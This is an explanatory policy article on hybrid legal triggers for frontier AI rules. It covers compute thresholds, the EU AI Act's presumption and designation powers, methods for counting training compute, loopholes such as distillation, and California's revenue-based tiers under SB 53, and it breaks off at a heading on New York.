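# Hybrid triggers for frontier AI rules: compute presumptions combined with capability-based designation

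## What a hybrid trigger is and why a compute figure is not enough

A hybrid trigger is a rule that determines which artificial intelligence (AI) models or developers fall under a set of strict legal duties. It combines a measurable threshold, usually the amount of computation used to train a model, with a power to include or exempt individual cases. A model above the threshold is covered unless its developer shows that it should not be, and a public authority may add a model below the threshold because of what that model can do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains such a trigger. Its strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

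A law or treaty that places strict duties on the most capable models has to state which models those are. A list of names goes out of date within months, and a phrase such as "the most advanced models" leaves developers unsure whether they are covered. Drafters ultimately care about whether a model could do great harm, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Most existing rules start with computation because developers can count it.

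### Terms and the basic rule

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is a total, unlike a processor's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an early and influential defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the AI Act, would occupy about 53,000 of these processors for a week.

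A compute figure can have legal effect through a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion that the law draws from one fact and keeps until the affected party disproves it. English courts, for instance, presume that a person missing for seven years is dead unless there is evidence that the person is alive. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than the figure has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. An exemption is a decision that a particular model above the figure is not subject to the strict rules. A designation is an authority's decision that a particular model is subject to them, whether or not it meets the figure.

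In words, a model falls under the strict rules if its compute exceeds the figure and nobody has exempted it, or if the authority has designated it. In symbols, for a model m:

Covered(m) = [C(m) > T and not E(m)] or D(m)

Here C(m) is the model's training compute, T is the compute figure, E(m) is true if the model holds an exemption, and D(m) is true if the authority has designated it. Because D(m) is outside the bracket, the authority can still designate an exempt model, for example if the developer improves a weak model after winning the exemption.

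Two simpler designs drop part of this formula. A fixed rule has no exemptions or designations, so it covers a model exactly when C(m) > T. US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, used a compute figure this way. Companies developing models above 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and share the results of adversarial testing. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

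A pure capability test depends only on whether a model performs above some level, not on compute. Companies apply such tests to their own models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as documents in which defined capabilities trigger tighter security and limits on release. The level can also be set relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier model or system as one that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks.

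### Two errors of a fixed rule

A fixed rule can catch a weak model or miss a capable one. The ten models below are invented. The compute figure is 10^25 FLOP, and a perfect judge would apply the strict rules to every model with a capability score of 70 or more.

| Model | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Capability score | Result under the fixed rule | What the hybrid adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
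| A | 40 | 91 | Covered, rightly | – |
| B | 15 | 84 | Covered, rightly | – |
| C | 6 | 78 | Covered, rightly | – |
| D | 5 | 48 | Covered, wrongly | Exemption |
| E | 2 | 72 | Covered, rightly | – |
| F | 1.2 | 41 | Covered, wrongly | Exemption |
| G | 0.8 | 76 | Missed | Designation |
| H | 0.5 | 35 | Left out, rightly | – |
| I | 0.3 | 71 | Missed | Designation |
| J | 0.01 | 12 | Left out, rightly | – |

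Moving the figure does not help much. Raising it to 5.5 × 10^25 excludes the weak models D and F, but also the capable model E. Lowering it to 2 × 10^24 brings in the capable models G and I, but also the weak model H. The hybrid keeps the figure and corrects the four mistakes (D, F, G and I) one by one, provided that somebody brings each case up and the authority judges it correctly. The developers of D and F will bring up their own cases, because they hold the evidence and want to escape the duties. The developers of G and I gain by keeping quiet, and nobody else has as strong a motive to report these models, so the authority has to find them itself.

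Both errors occur with real models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that the group treated as one of the weaker performers at that scale. It leaves out OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were far better at mathematics and code, because their small size suggests that they fell below the line. Even within one company, the model trained with more compute is not always the more capable one. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding, although it probably took less compute to train. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes that OpenAI itself found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a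 smaller model from Anthropic.

The right compute threshold was still disputed in December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He warned that a 10^26 threshold, which several American laws use, could miss powerful models. Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that 10^25 was too low. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at roughly 10^27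 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and expects the burden to fall on smaller developers.

The two accounts are compatible. McCandlish spoke of "most" Claude models, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest ones could therefore have used more compute. If both accounts are right, models near the frontier differ in training compute by a factor of ten or more, and a single compute threshold will sort them badly wherever it is set.

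### What an authority can know before training

A pure capability test makes no mistakes on the invented table, but compute is still useful, mainly because of timing and partly because real capability scores are contestable. A developer can tune a model to a particular benchmark, and experts disagree about which evaluations to trust.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "determination time" for the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and will do so anyway to budget for the run. Evaluation results require a trained model, and user numbers come later still. The AI Act makes use of the fact that compute can be known early. Under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the duty to notify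 can begin as soon as a provider knows that its model will meet the compute threshold. The Act is more cautious about capabilities, and Recital 111 acknowledges that their full range may become clear only after a model is on the market.

Waiting for capability tests does little harm when a duty begins at release, as incident reporting does, because the developer can test the model first and the authority can decide on the results. A licence to train, however, must be decided before there is a model to test. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should receive permission to train potentially risky frontier systems. An official deciding whether to grant that permission would have to rely on the compute estimate and the plan for the run.

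Some writers think control is possible only at this early point. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an agreement among states to prohibit training above a set amount of compute, and gives two reasons for acting before the model exists. First, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model, so there are many more places to watch once training ends. Second, a state cannot convince its rivals that it has deleted a dangerous model, because anyone with access can copy the weights, which take up only about a terabyte for the largest openly available models.

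On that view, designation after training comes too late for the cases that matter most, so the rule must rely mainly on the compute figure. Exemption remains more workable because it can depend on the purpose of a training run. Barnett would still permit some training, for example for narrow and safe uses, and an inspector can at least examine a stated purpose in advance. But Barnett also says a limit on training compute works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the limit are not dangerous. The main dispute about compute as a measure is whether the second condition still holds.

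### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on three correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They prefer it to the alternatives because it is a single number that a developer can calculate cheaply and early, and that a company renting out the computers can check without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold, with methods otherwise unchanged, gets a weaker model and so gains less by evading the rule.

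Training compute also rises with spending, so a compute threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing cost is about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run and about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator would have a handful of cases to examine.

Compute figures are hard to verify independently. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of control methods, Ansari (2026) credits Executive Order 14110 with showing that officials can administer compute reporting, but notes that both the American and European rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Outsiders can only estimate these figures. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates differed from known values by a factor of 2.2 on average, which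 is enough to put many models on the wrong side of a threshold.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, but should not decide which safeguards a model finally needs. Crude measures suit light, provisional duties, while more burdensome duties should wait for better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute figures but reach much the same conclusion. They argue that a compute figure should not stand alone and that, if legislators use one at all, it may work best as an easy first screen.

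### The case against it

The oldest objection to a fixed compute figure is that developers need less compute each year to build a model of given ability, so models just below the figure become more capable. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after ln 10 / ln g years. Estimates of g vary widely because few developers publish their training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of around 3 to 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60, a weighted average whose weights its author chose by judgement. The drop from 10^26 to 10^25 takes about 25 months if g is 3, a year if it is 10, and less than seven months if it is 60.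 Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed figure obsolete within a few years, and legislatures seldom amend statutes that fast.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, can produce bigger jumps. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how distillation can also transfer the abilities of newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, to much smaller models. A firm could train one large model, submit it to the strict rules, and then sell a small copy that has most of its skills but falls far below the compute figure.

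The third problem is that training compute does not include computation at the time of use. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best, without adding to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it used more compute while running. The AI Act's presumption and Executive Order 14110 both counted training compute and left out compute at the time of use.

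In their 2024 defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of general data, because later refinement usually added about 1 per cent. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Within months, by Epoch AI's account, new ways of refining models allowed developers to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The case for using compute as a first filter still holds, because it never depended on a tight correlation with risk, but the case for relying on compute alone is weaker.

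Other measurable quantities might work better than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on a common limit on pre-training loss, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss and capability data, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss is a more direct measure of capability than compute is, so a limit on it would automatically account for better algorithms. But a developer can only forecast loss before training, and loss, like compute, leaves out what a model gains from later refinement and from longer reasoning in use.

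Researchers disagree about whether rules should rely on compute figures. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some defend them, some reject them and some would accept them only alongside measures closer to risk. It suggested that a joint test of compute and evaluation results might improve on either alone. Part of the disagreement comes from differing aims. Belfield expects the compute figure to rise over time so that it continues to single out a few frontier systems, while Barnett would lower it whenever it becomes possible to train a dangerous model below it. A rising figure can work for a rule aimed at the leading models of the day, because those models use more compute as the field advances. If the rule is meant to keep a particular danger from ever existing, the figure has to fall as Barnett proposes, and more and more ordinary training runs will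 then exceed it and need exemptions.

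## Writing the compute presumption: the figure, the count and the duty to notify

The AI Act states its compute presumption in a single sentence. Article 51(2), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities when the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Anyone drafting a similar rule has to decide what exceeding the figure proves, which operations count towards it, when a developer must report, and who can change the number later. The Act specifies what exceeding the figure proves, but it leaves much of how to count the operations to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which alone enforces the rules on these models.

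### What the figure proves

The Act presumes that a model above the figure is as capable as the most advanced ones, not that it is dangerous. Article 51(1) classifies any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as one with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to such capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market. The provider must therefore investigate whether its model could cause harm, without officials first having to prove that it would. Because the presumption is about capability, a provider who contests it under Article 52(2) will mainly have to show how well or badly the model performs.

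The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. About 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), and Epoch AI had identified 33 by mid-2025. If the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, as David Sacks estimates, the law presumes that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP matches systems trained with about ninety times as much. Better training methods will sometimes make that true, but the presumption must be wrong more often than it was when the Act passed.

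The presumption also applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough indication, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it meets a lower threshold of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech meets this criterion but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. By the same reasoning, a weather model could exceed 10^25 FLOP without triggering the presumption. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

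### Counting the operations

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Recital 111 extends this to all activities meant to enhance the model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and generating synthetic data. Because no list of such activities could stay complete, the guidelines give a general rule that all compute contributing to the model's capabilities counts, in particular any that directly updates its parameters (the numbers it learns in training).

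The rule has some odd results. A developer who generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ten. But the developer need not count any of that compute if the data are publicly accessible, since public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Providers may also leave out the compute for safety testing, exploratory research and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade another model's answers. In distillation, they may even leave out the compute used to train the parent model.

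A provider can estimate the total from the machines or from the model. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak they actually achieve. The architecture-based method instead counts the operations that the model's design requires. For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), the total is approximately

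C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

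6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 80 per cent above the figure. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 processors, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would do this work in about 53 days if they achieved 40 per cent of their peak.

Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. If the same processors ran at only 20 per cent utilisation over the same 53 days, they would perform 9.1 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Both utilisation rates are realistic, since *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

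For 23 models with both kinds of estimate, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both and that the law use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission chose a looser rule, under which a provider may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. If one method gives 9.0 × 10^24 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. Under the Commission's rule, the provider could report the lower estimate if it honestly thought that estimate was better. With a 30 per cent margin, a model with a reported estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold.

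These choices make little difference for a model at 1.8 × 10^25 operations. But with 100 billion parameters instead of 200 billion, the count falls to 9.0 × 10^24, and small choices about what to include determine whether the model crosses the threshold. The table varies one assumption at a time. In the synthetic-data rows, an existing model of the same size generates 10 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer keeps 1 trillion of them among the 15 trillion used for training.

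| What the developer does, and what the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Adds later training worth 1% of pre-training | 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| Adds later training that makes up 20% of the total | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| Keeps synthetic data private; all generated tokens count (the Commission's rule) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| Keeps synthetic data private; only the tokens used count | 9.2 × 10^24 | Below |
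| Publishes the synthetic data; none of it counts | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |

The 1 per cent in the second row was typical when Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training. Erben and colleagues put later training at roughly 20 per cent of total training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and said they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier. A law that counted only pre-training would already leave out a substantial share of the compute used to train such a model.

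A model's design can also put it above or below the threshold. A "mixture-of-experts" model activates only part of its network for each token. If the 200-billion-parameter model in the example used 40 billion parameters at a time, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the threshold is measured in operations, not parameters. If a developer assembled such a model from three existing ones, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total under the guidelines would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the three, arguing that combined models mostly draw on capabilities their parts already have. They acknowledged that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's rule is harder to evade, but it will cover some combined models that are no better than their parts.

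### Modified models and loopholes

When a provider trains its own model further, the extra compute is added to the model's total. The Commission treats a modification by another firm differently, because otherwise thousands of small firms that adapt published models could take on the duties of a frontier developer. Under its indicative test, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the firm must notify the Commission.

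For the model in the worked example, a third of the original's compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training all its parameters on another 5 trillion tokens. A firm that neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute must instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 2.8 trillion tokens for this model. The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large now and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

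The indicative test can leave no one obliged to notify when a modification falls just below its threshold. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the presumption figure, but the first firm's own training did not reach that figure. The second firm does not become a provider under the test because it added only 31 per cent of the original compute. Neither firm would have to notify anyone unless the Commission decided that the modification had changed the model significantly despite its size.

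Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at 15 per cent, which would catch this case. They start from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Reducing loss by 2 per cent, about the smallest change they could distinguish from noise, then requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up. They proposed the rule for Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Their threshold has a clearer basis as a test for new general capabilities than the Commission's threshold of one third, which the Commission justifies only by saying it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. But a small improvement in loss may not affect risk in practice, and a lower threshold would give more firms the duties of a provider.

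Fine-tuning is one of four techniques that, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, let a developer gain capability without a matching increase in the compute count. The AI Act largely covers fine-tuning by counting "cumulative" compute, where a single provider does all the training. This only partly covers model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the enlarged one. The Act counts both rounds of training, but expansion reaches a given performance with 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training from scratch, and the Act does not adjust the count for this difference. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the European figure to 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

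Reusing an existing model saves more compute, since distillation and related methods can cut the amount needed for a given ability up to about tenfold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a large "incognito" model above the figure, never markets it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. They suggest either regulating every model distilled from one above the figure or lowering the figure tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 in Europe. The Commission's guidelines, published later, leave this loophole open because they let a provider exclude the larger model's training compute. The provider must still count the compute used to generate any private synthetic data with the larger model, but this is usually a small fraction of that model's training compute.

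The remaining technique is to spend more compute on each answer. By the estimates Pistillo and Villalobos use, spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the excess into training compute, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP but run at a thousand times the usual compute per answer would count as 10^26. This would be hard to administer because the provider cannot know before training how long customers will let the model reason, and because the conversion rate differs between tasks. In mathematics and coding, much larger increases in compute per answer continue to improve results.

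All these corrections depend on conversion factors from experiments that, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, were not designed to measure them. A law that fixed a factor of ten for distillation would over-count many ordinary small models. Erben and colleagues add that each new counting definition encourages developers to find designs that meet its wording but not its purpose. They also note that the count need not be perfect under the AI Act, because the Commission can designate a model below the figure. A drafter who can rely on that power can keep the counting rule fairly simple, but without it the law would not cover any model that the count wrongly left below the figure.

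### When the provider must give notice

The presumption is of little use unless the authority learns that a model has met it. Article 52(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Because the provider has to budget for the compute in advance, the second alternative usually means the duty arises before the training run starts.

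Under the guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total before the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two-week notice period begins. If it does not, the provider must keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including later training, and notify if the total will exceed the threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model in the table might need no notice when pre-training starts but need one months later, when its developer decides on a long course of further training.

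The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. In the worked example, the provider would report 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second digit implies more precision than the estimate has, since a 30 per cent margin around 1.8 runs from about 1.3 to 2.3. The figure is still more useful to the Commission than "above 10^25", because a model just over the threshold and one at nine times the threshold need different amounts of attention.

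The two-week notification deadline is long compared with how far ahead developers know they will exceed the figure. Erben and colleagues infer from the little that companies publish that a developer is typically certain of this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. A provider who knows three weeks ahead must therefore notify at least a week before the start, but one who knows only a week ahead may notify a week after training has begun. Article 52 does not require either provider to wait for a reply, so the notice gives the Commission early information but no power to block the run. A drafter who wanted officials to approve training runs would need an earlier deadline and an explicit duty to wait.

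Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer send one notice when it commits the compute, which they put at three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. The first notice would include the number and type of processors, their expected utilisation, the expected duration of training and the model's basic design, so that officials could use both counting methods and compare the results. This sequence seems sensible, since before training the developer can report little except its plan.

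A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It can also designate an unreported model itself, and the strict duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Detecting unreported models is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, protecting employees who report violations, and keeping a register of large computing clusters. Cloud companies could also check usage from their own records, but it is unclear whether the AI Act gives officials access to those records.

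### Changing the figure

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and may add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. It does so through a delegated act, which changes a non-essential part of an EU law without a new legislative procedure.

Article 97 of the Act sets out who can stop a delegated act. The Commission must consult experts named by the member states before adopting the act, then send it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Either body can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so no single government can prevent a change. Developers have no formal say at this stage. Parliament and Council can only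 accept or reject the new figure, not substitute their own, although either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

The procedure is quick by legislative standards, but the Commission has been slow to use it. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025) reported in MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. Experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also called for an increase, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the figure among its priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*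 (2026) noted that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 includes that year's amendments from the Digital Omnibus on AI, but marks none in Article 51 or Article 52. The Commission's power to fine took effect six days later with the original figure in place.

Erben and colleagues observe that more efficient training is a reason to lower the figure, while a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of capability are reasons to raise it. They recommended 10^26 so that the Commission could concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models, with a review twice a year. Their case was strong in 2025, when 10^25 already covered models a generation behind. It is weaker after Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026, because at 10^26 the Commission would have to find and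 designate most of those models one by one.

Erben and colleagues also considered updating the figure by formula, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The Commission would not have to decide on each update, but one company's training run would determine everyone else's duties. If a single developer went from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the figure would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and rival models between those two figures would no longer be covered by the presumption, even though they were as capable as before. The formula also needs reliable reports of the largest run, which developers seldom publish.

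The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a definition based on capabilities. Its author, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, finds no strong technical basis for the current figures. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Executive Order 14110 adopted it in 2023, but Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants the US Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. She says the EU already does a version of this, because its definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier and the Commission can change the figure, whereas California requires only an annual reassessment.

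Such a definition would still need a compute figure beside it for the period before a model exists. One companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from many benchmarks into a few capability measures and using these to identify models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission could then keep the compute figure for early notice and check it periodically against measured performance, raising the figure if most models just above it turned out to be far behind the leaders.

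Frequent changes make it harder for developers to plan training and products over several years. Erben and colleagues describe a developer whose model falls outside the rules when training starts but inside them by release, because the counting definition changed in between. A drafter can reduce that risk by applying a new figure or counting rule only to training runs that begin after it takes effect. But when the figure falls, this leaves existing models outside the presumption even if they are as capable as the new ones it covers, and the authority would have to designate them individually.

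## Adding a revenue test: the American statutes and bills

American legislators have dealt with the errors of a compute threshold mainly by adding a financial one. In California and New York, and in several bills before Congress, coverage depends on both compute and how much money the developer earns or spends. These rules are mostly fixed and seldom allow an official to bring in a model because of what it can do, whereas the EU's AI Act relies on officials to exempt and designate individual models.

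The compute threshold selects models, while the revenue threshold selects developers that can afford the duties. Much of the cost of writing a safety plan, hiring evaluators and protecting model weights is the same for a small firm as for a large one. Revenue is also easy to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. But it does not measure what a model can do, and it is an imperfect measure of ability to pay. For example, a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing can afford a compliance department more easily than many firms with $500 million in sales.

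A revenue test also makes a low compute threshold easier to defend. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which David Sacks warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a 10^25 FLOP threshold, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Under a $500 million revenue test, a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sold $20 million of services would not face the strict rules, but a large company with the same model would.

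### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, sets out the definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started training one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

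| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year |
| Report at a model's release | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
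| Use inside the company | No duty | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Employees who report dangers | Do not retaliate | Provide an anonymous internal channel |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

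A developer below the revenue threshold need not mention safety in its release report. With $400 million in revenue, for example, it can release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk, although it may not make materially false statements about such risk. The test also takes effect late for a fast-growing company. If a developer's sales jump from $50 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, it owes only the lower tier's duties until January 2028, and a year is long enough in this industry to train and release several generations of model.

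Even a large developer owes these duties only for its frontier models. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to. Anthropic's revenue places it in the upper tier if it has trained even one frontier model, but it would not have to publish risk assessments when releasing the many Claude models that, according to Sam McCandlish, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

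No California official can correct this by designating a model. SB 1047, the more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to update the bill's scope by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General, but the legislature removed that power while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The same series of amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The Department of Technology can now only recommend new definitions, and any change requires a new statute.

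Each year the department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider the standards of other jurisdictions. It may then recommend replacing the compute and revenue criteria with ones based on capabilities. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

The final law does not fully follow the advice behind it. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at his request, then urged policymakers to make sure both the figures and the metrics could change. An annual report achieves this only if legislators act on it. Leaving the decision to legislators does keep them directly responsible for which companies face penalties, which is the usual argument against letting an agency change a law's scope.

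### New York's change of test

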